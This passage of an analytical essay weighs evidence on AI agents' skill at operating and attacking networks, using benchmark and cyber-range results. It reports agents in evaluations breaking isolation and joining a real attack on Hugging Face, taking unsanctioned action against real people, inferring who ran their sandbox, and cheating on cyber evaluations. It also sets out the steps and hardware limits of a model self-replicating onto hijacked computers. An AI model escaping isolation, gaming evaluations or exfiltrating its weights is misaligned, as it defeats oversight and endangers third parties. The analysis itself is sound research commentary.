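Another experiment shows what the scaffold contributed. Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the instructions as well as choose them, replacing Incalmo's five conventional programs. The model then succeeded on none of three networks. When it replaced only one program, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which one. So the model could do some of the individual jobs but couldn't yet do all of them reliably enough in sequence.

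A little arithmetic makes this less surprising. If a task has ten steps, each step works 80 percent of the time, and one failure ruins the whole task, the chance of success is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If each step independently works 98 percent of the time, the chance that ten steps all work is about 0.82. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this figure is only illustrative. But it suggests why reliable programs can make a large difference on a long task even when the model is right most of the time. It also suggests that a moderate improvement in the model's reliability could remove much of the need for those programs.

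The 37 successes are weaker evidence about ordinary networks than they seem, because nobody was defending the emulated networks and all their weaknesses were publicly known. Anthropic also notes that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these tests in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. Part of the skill shown in the right-hand column therefore came from people who knew roughly what the agent would encounter.

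The model's understanding still mattered. Singer and colleagues think that on the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model didn't understand that a network can look different from different places within it. An agent that blames the library's website for its own missing network route makes a similar mistake. Better programs for carrying out instructions wouldn't correct this mistake, although Singer and colleagues think a better record of which machines can reach which others might.

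### Newer models with standard tools

If skill is moving into the weights, newer models should need Incalmo less. Anthropic's reports allow a rough comparison over time. In the June 2025 report, which was based on an earlier version of the research, none of six models completed an attack on any of ten networks without Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, obtaining one file.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic report that the model succeeded on "a minority of the networks" with only a shell and standard open-source security tools. One of these networks imitated that of Equifax, a credit agency that suffered a costly data breach in 2017, and Sonnet 4.5 could obtain all the simulated personal data in it. In Singer and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4 with the best shell-based system got data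 from only one of that network's databases.

This is probably the best evidence that models themselves are gaining this kind of skill, but the shift from relying on the surrounding software was far from complete. Anthropic reports on a companion page that Sonnet 4.5, using standard tools, succeeded in two of five trials on one cyber range (a simulated network for testing). It made no meaningful progress on five of nine ranges without the toolkit. The ranges again had no active defences. More recent models have gone further, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has observed Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks.

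Sonnet 4.5's improvement was partly deliberate. In October 2025, Anthropic said a small research team had worked on the model's ability to find and repair weaknesses in code and to test simulated security systems. The team says it avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as writing malware. Some of the skill may have carried over to the attack tests anyway, since finding a weakness is useful to both attackers and defenders. This is again "native" in the learning sense, because the model got better at operating on networks after people trained it on related work.

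The standard security programs that Sonnet 4.5 used also contain years of other people's expertise. On some of the networks, the model no longer needed someone to translate its intentions into commands, but it still depended on the programs that those commands started.

### Two scores for one model on one day

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all the games, and the scoring compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the organisation behind the benchmark published two best scores for it, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, with the same weights and the same games.

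ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can continue.

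ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so their difference slightly overstates the effect of the harness at maximum effort. More strikingly, reasoning effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness and very little in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

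OpenAI had offered an explanation two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

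When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself and has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the software around a model affects its score.

The Provider Adapter gives the model back its own earlier thinking. It contains no knowledge of the games, whereas Incalmo's programs contain knowledge of how to carry out the work. The skill behind the 99.9 percent is therefore the model's own, and the Standard harness prevented the model from using all of it.

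The 62.7 percent score suits ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models through one minimal interface. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A company choosing a model for its own work would probably care more about the other score, because the company can turn on the same features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points came from changing the model within the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 from then changing the harness and the effort setting.

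Dividing the credit in the other order would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same hidden games. OpenAI's test used the public games, where the two settings added 25 points. If they added as much on the hidden games, the harness would account for about 25 of the 92.1 points and the model for about 67. So the new model was a large improvement by either calculation, though a smaller one than the headlines implied.

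The games are a limited guide to networks because their rules are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. On a live network, other people change things while the agent is working. But the reason for the gap probably applies to networks too. An agent that forgets why it ruled out a faulty server an hour ago may investigate that server again, however good its reasoning was the first time.

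### Expertise and memory

The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate the expertise a scaffold supplies from the memory it manages. A better model can learn to do without the expertise, as mini-swe-agent suggests for software repair and Sonnet 4.5 for some of the test networks. But weights don't normally change while an agent works, so anything it discovers about a particular network has to stay in its context or in a file, and the scaffold controls what is kept. I therefore expect memory to keep mattering on long tasks even if specialist toolkits become unnecessary.

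Models can also build part of the scaffold themselves. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, which let it run its own code. For a maze-like game, the model wrote a program to find routes, added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the harness supplied only a place to run code, and the skill in those tools came from the model's weights.

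*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* calls agent-computer interfaces "transitional mechanisms" and argues that developers should redesign the software itself to "natively support machine invocation". If that is right, most present software suits people better than it suits models, which counts against the view that models are native to software.

Scaffolds are easy to obtain, which matters for arguments about confinement. Mini-swe-agent is tiny, and Incalmo is about 8,000 lines of code that anyone can download. A company that tests its model with a poor scaffold may therefore underestimate what someone else could do with the same weights.

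## How well AI agents operate networks today, and what explains the improvement

Most work on a network is maintenance, such as finding out why a service is slow or adding a machine without disrupting the others. Tests of this work often give every model the same tools and scaffold, so that differences in scores come from the models.

### Finding faults

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduced NIKA, a benchmark of 640 network incidents covering 54 kinds of fault. It runs on emulated networks, in which software on an ordinary computer imitates the switches and servers. The agent has to work out whether anything is wrong, where the fault is, and what caused it. For each incident, the benchmark stores the faulty device, the faulty component and the cause. For example, (switch1, eth0, link_down) means that the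 connection at port eth0 of the first switch has failed.

Wang and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same set of more than 30 tools and ran each model twice on 150 incidents:

| Model | Noticed a fault | Located it | Identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

The first column is the weakest evidence because every incident seems to have contained a fault, so an agent that always reported one would have scored 100 percent. A fault's location or cause is much harder to guess.

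Only 1.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's tool calls and 0.7 percent of GPT-5's produced an error, but the models had more trouble working out what the results meant. GPT-5 located 97 percent of failed links, which have direct symptoms, but only 58 percent of faults involving overload or a shortage of resources. It often gave these faults a vague diagnosis, such as "link unstable", even when error counts and dropped packets pointed to a deeper cause. GPT-5 also checked whether applications worked more often than GPT-5-mini did, for instance by requesting a web page, as the library's agent did. Many of the faults slow an application down without cutting the connection, so an agent that tests only connections will miss them.

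Wang and colleagues built networks of three sizes, averaging about 11, 27 and 101 machines, though many organisations have thousands. The agents noticed faults about equally well at every size, but they got worse at locating them as the networks grew. The two stronger models also used nearly twice as many tokens on the largest networks as on the smallest.

Specialised systems can do much better on the network they were built for. Wang and colleagues cite BiAn, a system that helps operators at Alibaba Cloud. It identified the faulty device with 95.5 percent accuracy across 357 incidents. Alibaba hasn't published those incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the system and how much from easier faults.

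### Making changes safely

NIKA tests diagnosis but not repair. Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, tested both. In their repair tasks, a program takes a healthy network, introduces faults that the agent isn't told about, and asks the agent to restore it. Each command a(t) turns the present state of the network s(t) into the next one:

s(t+1) = E(s(t), a(t))

E stands for whatever the network does in response to the command. A repair is correct if the final state works as the healthy network did. It is safe only if every state along the way satisfies the network's rules, for example that no working service goes down. If an agent repaired the library's website but cut off its email for ten minutes while doing so, the repair would be correct but unsafe.

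Zhou and colleagues built five agents on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024. The agents were correct 24 percent of the time on average, and even the best stayed below 60 percent. Some found correct answers that broke the rules, and others were too cautious to solve the problem. They also list a reported score of 100 percent on NetConfEval, an older benchmark in which a model writes a configuration from a description. The model doesn't have to discover the state of the network in that benchmark, which may explain much of the difference.

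With fewer than 200 questions, the average score rose to 38 percent and the agents' ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Zhou and colleagues needed more than 4,000 generated questions to reliably tell the agents' performance apart.

Agents also did poorly in early results from ITBench, a test of broader IT work with 94 scenarios covering keeping services running, security compliance and controlling costs. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 13.8 percent of the scenarios about keeping services running and 25.2 percent of those about security compliance. It argues that a realistic test should include out-of-date or conflicting records, limit the available tools and require agents to recover from changes that go wrong.

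One newer benchmark, *NetConfArena* (2026), has agents configure an emulated network, then tests the result and examines the steps the agent took. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, three times each. With so few tasks, doing well on one more can raise a score by about 8 percentage points. They plan to expand the set to 40 to 60 tasks.

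GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the scores on NIKA and NetArena are probably a lower limit on what the leading models of December 2026 would score.

### Complete jobs and partial credit

Some administrative work requires graphical programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on whole jobs at a desktop computer, where they have to keep track of files, messages, web services and several applications over hundreds of steps, while some of the information changes. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a scaffold, reports that the benchmark has 108 tasks and that the median time for a person is about 1.6 hours.

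The benchmark produces two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes in full. Partial accuracy is the average share of credit it earns per task. An agent that does 90 percent of every task but finishes none has a partial accuracy of 90 percent and a binary accuracy of zero.

Whether partly finished work is useful depends on the job. If an agent corrects 90 of 100 spreadsheets, someone has only ten left to do. But if it moves a library's website to a new server and does everything except update the DNS record, visitors are worse off than if it had never started.

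*LongHorizon-Harness* also shows a weakness in how researchers sometimes run such tests. In some tasks, the agent must ask a user for information or permission, and a language model plays the user. The paper used the same model configuration for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator, so a misunderstanding shared by all three could go unnoticed.

### AISI's simulated company networks

The most detailed recent evidence on the leading models comes from tests of how well they carry out cyberattacks, most of it from AISI. The institute first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test one skill at a time, so AISI also built cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack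 on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

| Range | Model | Date of report | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
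| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also gives the average number of steps on The Last Ones, which was 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs reached all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged

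(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18

When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 typically did. Its advantage came mainly from the runs in which it got past the difficult middle of the range and finished.

The newer version's six successes are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because two equally good versions given ten runs each would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which the first version never did.

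Cooling Tower results support only limited conclusions about a model's ability to attack industrial systems. The first model version got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office computing, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Three later successes in the seven-step simulation don't establish that a model could disrupt a real plant.

Both ranges leave out much of what protects a real company. They have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

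### A range with stronger protections

AISI designed Zero Energy partly to answer these doubts. It spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the earlier ranges, the builders had deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the builders left none in Zero Energy and that the two Astra models found their own. The models worked without human help and with their safeguards against cyberattack switched off.

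Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the table shows 11 rather than 12 for GPT-6 Astra because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one run short. Twelve successes in twelve runs is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model will always succeed, since one that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result.

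GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses about the network and devised experiments to test them, a kind of behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-5 often failed to do this on NIKA and tended to stop at the first plausible explanation. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but this is some evidence that newer models have improved at the inference that network work requires.

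A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended by giving the models more access to internal systems from the start, though no login credentials. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but forgotten equipment is often a weakness, so its absence may have made the range harder than many real networks.

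Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepted the result as a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Some sceptics had thought the earlier claims were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. In AISI's results for The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 also completed as many runs as the first version of Mythos Preview. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique. But if two companies reached the same level within weeks, it is less likely that one company simply exaggerated the ability.

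A more serious worry is that models sometimes cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes an unintended shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it didn't use, so a success count is more convincing when someone has read the records of the runs.

Success in these ranges doesn't establish that a model would make a good administrator. An attacker needs to find only one route that works and can usually try again after failing, especially if nobody is watching, while an administrator has to keep everything else running. An agent that reached its goal but brought down half the network would fail by NetArena's standard, but The Last Ones has no such rule.

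### Agents that affected real systems

In 2026, agents also reached systems outside their tests. The best-known case is a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cyber evaluation. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

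AISI also had an incident, in which agents took what it calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine evaluation. A later post identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. In an earlier experiment, AISI had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

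These cases show that at least some agents have been able to change real systems that their operators never meant them to touch, which a simulated network can't show. But they don't provide a success rate, because the victim and the developer investigate an attack that works, while failed attempts may never come to anyone's attention. An attack by 700 agents is also poor evidence of what one could do alone.

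*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, says that the risk increasingly comes from the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. This fits the Hugging Face case better than the report's other claims, that the case was the work of "an AI model" and that the model has become the attacker. OpenAI had supplied the agents with computers and tools, and the barriers around the test failed. In the terms used by Sharkey and colleagues, the agents had a reachable capability that the people running the test had not accounted for.

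### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was just as digital as GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts a year later.

A property that stays the same can't by itself account for the difference. Let D be 1 if a system is digital and 0 if it isn't, and let X stand for everything else about it, including its size, its training and its tools. Its rate of success on some task is then f(D, X), and the improvement from an older model to a newer one is

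f(1, X_new) − f(1, X_old)

AI agents have become better at operating networks, so something that affects their performance must have changed. Better training is the obvious candidate, along with better scaffolds and larger token budgets.

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came from the same company within months of each other, on the Zero Energy range. One never solved it, while the other solved it in every run it finished. Knowing only that both were made of software would have given no reason to expect different results. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o made little progress after its first few steps, while newer models kept making progress as AISI let them use more tokens.

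METR's time horizons show a similar improvement on software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even with a 20 percent cut, the figure for Opus 4.5 would be more than 70 times GPT-4's. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't measure longer horizons reliably.

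These figures measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, which would be unacceptable for most work on a live network. Its horizon for reliable work is shorter. A model may also struggle with something a person does in a minute, yet easily complete a task that takes a person all day.

AISI measures a model's time horizon on cyber tasks as the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI calculates from METR's data that the equivalent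 horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

AISI notes several limits to its estimate. Human experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the times for the rest are experts' guesses. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure how good such models are. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do with more. However, the estimate from before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The improvement is large enough to be clear despite these limits, though its exact rate is uncertain.

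### Could being digital still be a necessary condition?

A defender of the phrase "native to software" can object that being digital may still matter even though it stayed constant, because it might be what allowed better training to have its effect. Similarly, oxygen doesn't explain why a fire started at noon, since it was in the room before anyone struck a match, but there would have been no fire without it.

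This is true, since nobody could have trained GPT-6 Astra if it had no weights to adjust. But being digital is neither necessary nor sufficient for skill with networks, as the human engineer and the protein-folding model illustrated. If someone wants to know whether a model can operate a hospital's network, they can conclude from its being digital only that it is the kind of thing that could have been trained to do so.

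The objection is stronger if it is about the speed of improvement. A digital system may gain more from a month of training than a person gains from a month of practice. D would then affect how much difference a change in X makes, just as the newer model in the invented table of network repairs gained more from good tools than the older one did. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra can't settle this, because both are digital. We would need to compare digital learners with people.

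The fact that a model is digital is not evidence that it can operate networks competently, because GPT-4 was digital too and could not. Being digital may still contribute to progress.

### "It only predicts text"

Some people make the opposite mistake and argue that a language model can't really operate a network because it only predicts the next token. They too are inferring a system's abilities from a general description of what it is.

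Old and new models both produce their output one token at a time, so this can't explain why GPT-4o made little progress on AISI's easier company network and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest every time. It doesn't set an obvious upper limit either, since GPT-5 located faults on NIKA by writing tool calls the same way.

The word "only" also leaves out the reinforcement learning that can follow text prediction in training. In the multiplication experiments described earlier, reinforcement learning made the models accurate while they still wrote one token at a time.

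The competence claim is only that a model can find out the state of a network and change it as intended. A model may be able to do this without understanding anything. If an agent repairs the library's DNS record, the website works again whether or not the agent understands what a library is. A lack of understanding would matter here if it caused failures, for instance on networks unlike any in the training data, and testing the model on such networks would show whether it does.

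This kind of testing gives good reasons to doubt present agents. GPT-5 gave vague diagnoses when the symptoms were indirect, agents built on GPT-4o sometimes broke the rules while solving a problem, and no Astra model has had to get past a security team in AISI's published ranges. A new test could show that any of these doubts no longer applies to the next model, whereas the observation that a model predicts text will still apply, however well or badly that model performs.

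## What being digital does contribute: copying, speed and cheap practice

Being digital may help a model improve faster than a person could, because people can copy, stop, restart and change software but can't do the same to a brain. The best case for calling AI "native to software" starts from these facts and doesn't depend on the claim that models perceive networks directly.

Writers listed the advantages well before language models could use tools. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what might put a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, ahead of people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a list of ten advantages, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, reprints it. These are the properties that matter most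 for work on networks:

| Property | What it allows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | A new copy starts with everything the original had learned | Access to the weights and somewhere to store them |
| Parallel running | Many copies work at once | Hardware for each copy, and work that splits into parts or is worth repeating |
| Pausing | An agent stops and later continues from the same point | A saved context, and surroundings that haven't changed in the meantime |
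| Editing | Developers, or the model itself, change how it works | Knowing which changes help, or a way to test many of them |
| Speed | The model thinks faster than a person | Fast hardware, and a task that doesn't wait for slower things |

Sotala says it is an open question how far digital minds could realise such advantages. He concludes that copying depends on having enough hardware, and that nearly all the advantages other than hardware and copying depend on minds being easy enough to modify.

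Neither list includes skill at operating other computers. Bostrom comes closest when he discusses new mental modules. Seeing feels effortless to us because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, and he expects that an artificial mind with similar machinery for programming would have a big advantage over people. Sotala gives Yudkowsky's codic cortex as an example. Editing would make it possible to add such a module, but somebody, possibly the AI itself, would have to design it first.

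### How much speed helps

Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. A language model doesn't work ten million times faster than a person, because each token takes billions of operations. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range still took 15.4 hours.

A much smaller advantage could still matter. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. He also cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a program gains from extra processors. The formula applies equally well to a job of which only a fraction f gets n times faster:

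speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose the library's agent spends 90 percent of its time thinking and 10 percent waiting for servers to reply. If its thinking becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2 times faster. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the job could not become more than 10 times faster. Sotala mentions the standard response that extra computing power can go into doing a bigger job instead of finishing the same job sooner. For example, the agent could examine twenty other servers while it waits for one.

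Lohn expects AI to speed up security work mainly where a human analyst is the bottleneck, since computers already automate much of the rest. He adds that attackers sometimes work slowly on purpose to avoid attention, in which case faster thinking helps them little.

### What one copy costs

Sotala contrasts copying a digital mind with raising a child. When he wrote, raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and a person typically needs two or three decades before they can do productive work. A digital mind can be ready very quickly, at no cost "other than access to the hardware required to run it".

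For today's largest models, that exception is expensive. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download, after what Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, describes as three weeks of extra training. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. Sending them over a link that carries a billion bits per second takes

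(1.05 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds

or 2 hours and 20 minutes. A link with a tenth of that capacity would need almost a day, while a fast connection inside a datacentre, at 100 billion bits per second, would need less than a minute and a half. Lohn counts bandwidth and memory among the hard limits that would apply even to an AI better than the best human experts.

To run at a useful speed, a copy has to fit into the memory of accelerators such as GPUs. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the widely used A100 and H100. The weights of Large 4 take up 1,050 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least fourteen of these accelerators for the weights alone, or eight of the newer H200, which has 141 gigabytes. The context and the operating system need memory too. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the examples in Mistral's own description of the model all use eight accelerators.

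The model uses only about 52 billion of its parameters to produce any one token. It is divided into specialised parts called experts, and each step uses four of the 128, plus one that every step uses. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

Compression reduces the memory the model needs. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the official four-bit version takes about 610 gigabytes and needs four of NVIDIA's newer B200 or B300 accelerators. Outside developers have compressed the model to about 300 gigabytes, and in one case to 233. Spider's Web reports that the model runs on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. At that speed, the 8,749 tokens that GPT-5 used on an average long multiplication would take nearly ten minutes. Lautier also notes that nobody has published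 measurements of how much quality the smallest versions lose. NVIDIA says it compressed one of its own models from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes and kept its accuracy on nearly every benchmark, so the loss can be small, though NVIDIA is reporting on its own product.

These figures cast doubt on an estimate in Sotala's survey. He asked how many copies a digital mind could run on hijacked home computers if it were no better at hijacking them than the best criminals of 2012, whose largest networks had perhaps 350,000 machines. A volunteer computing project with 290,000 machines could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the time. Sotala supposed that home computers would become 100 times faster and that one mind would need 10¹³ operations per second:

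(350,000 / 290,000) × 10¹⁵ × 100 / 10¹³ ≈ 12,000 copies

He called this relatively conservative, but it adds up processing power as if it were all in one place, and it leaves out memory. A gaming computer usually has 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory, so even a 298-gigabyte version of Large 4 would have to be spread over at least ten of them. The computers would have to exchange partial results over home internet connections for every token. A smaller model would avoid this problem but would probably be less skilled.

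### More copies of the same skill

Bostrom writes that each new copy of an artificial mind can start "endowed with all the knowledge accumulated by its predecessors". The copy also inherits the gaps in that knowledge, so making a million copies of a model that can't repair a DNS record won't produce one that can.

Copies are much more useful when the model sometimes succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and k attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

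1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |

With p = 0.05, at least one of twenty independent copies will succeed about two times in three. This is a large advantage that no single human expert has, and small tests can miss it. A model that succeeds 0.3 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of failing all ten runs of a test, and its testers may conclude that it lacks the skill. Yet in a thousand independent attempts, the same model would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A score of zero out of ten is therefore weak evidence that a system able to run very many copies would fail.

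The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance on half of all networks and no chance on the other half, because it misunderstands something about them. Its average success rate is still 5 percent. But on a network chosen at random, the chance that at least one of twenty copies succeeds is

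0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.44

instead of 0.64, and it will never exceed 0.5 however many copies try. The three networks on which Incalmo failed in every trial may have been of the second kind. Lohn has a similar worry about AI on a large scale. A single bias in a widely copied system affects everything it does, whereas many separate people would have different biases, some of which would cancel out. A developer can make the attempts more varied by changing the instructions or by mixing several models, though this only helps if the other instructions or models don't share the misunderstanding.

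The formula also counts only successes, so it suits tasks where failed attempts do no harm, which is seldom true of maintenance. If each attempt to repair the library's website has a 2 percent chance of breaking its email, the chance that the email survives twenty attempts is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. One correct repair doesn't undo damage from the other attempts. An intruder who is being watched has a related problem, because a failed attempt may lead the owner to close the route the next copy would have tried.

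Sharing a goal might help identical copies work together, but it doesn't guarantee coordination. Bostrom expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the conflicts of interest that slow down human organisations. Even so, two agents that both want the library's website to work could each change the record without telling the other, and each could then mistake the other's change for a new fault.

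### A copy needs somewhere to run

When a company starts another thousand copies of its own model, its staff and ordinary software do the copying, so the model needs no skill for it. But a model trying to copy itself to a machine that its developer doesn't control would have to get access to its own weights, transfer about a terabyte without anyone stopping it, find suitable hardware, and get an inference server working there. These are all network tasks, so it is circular to argue that a model would be good at operating networks because it can copy itself.

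In controlled tests, AISI has found that models can do many of the separate tasks that self-replication would involve. But as with the ten-step task described earlier, a model that usually succeeds at each part may still fail at the whole.

Getting the weights of a model like Large 4 is trivial because anyone can download them, but running a copy still requires hardware.

### How practice produces skill

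Training is where being digital contributes most to a model's competence. Computer work has four features that make it unusually easy for a model to learn.

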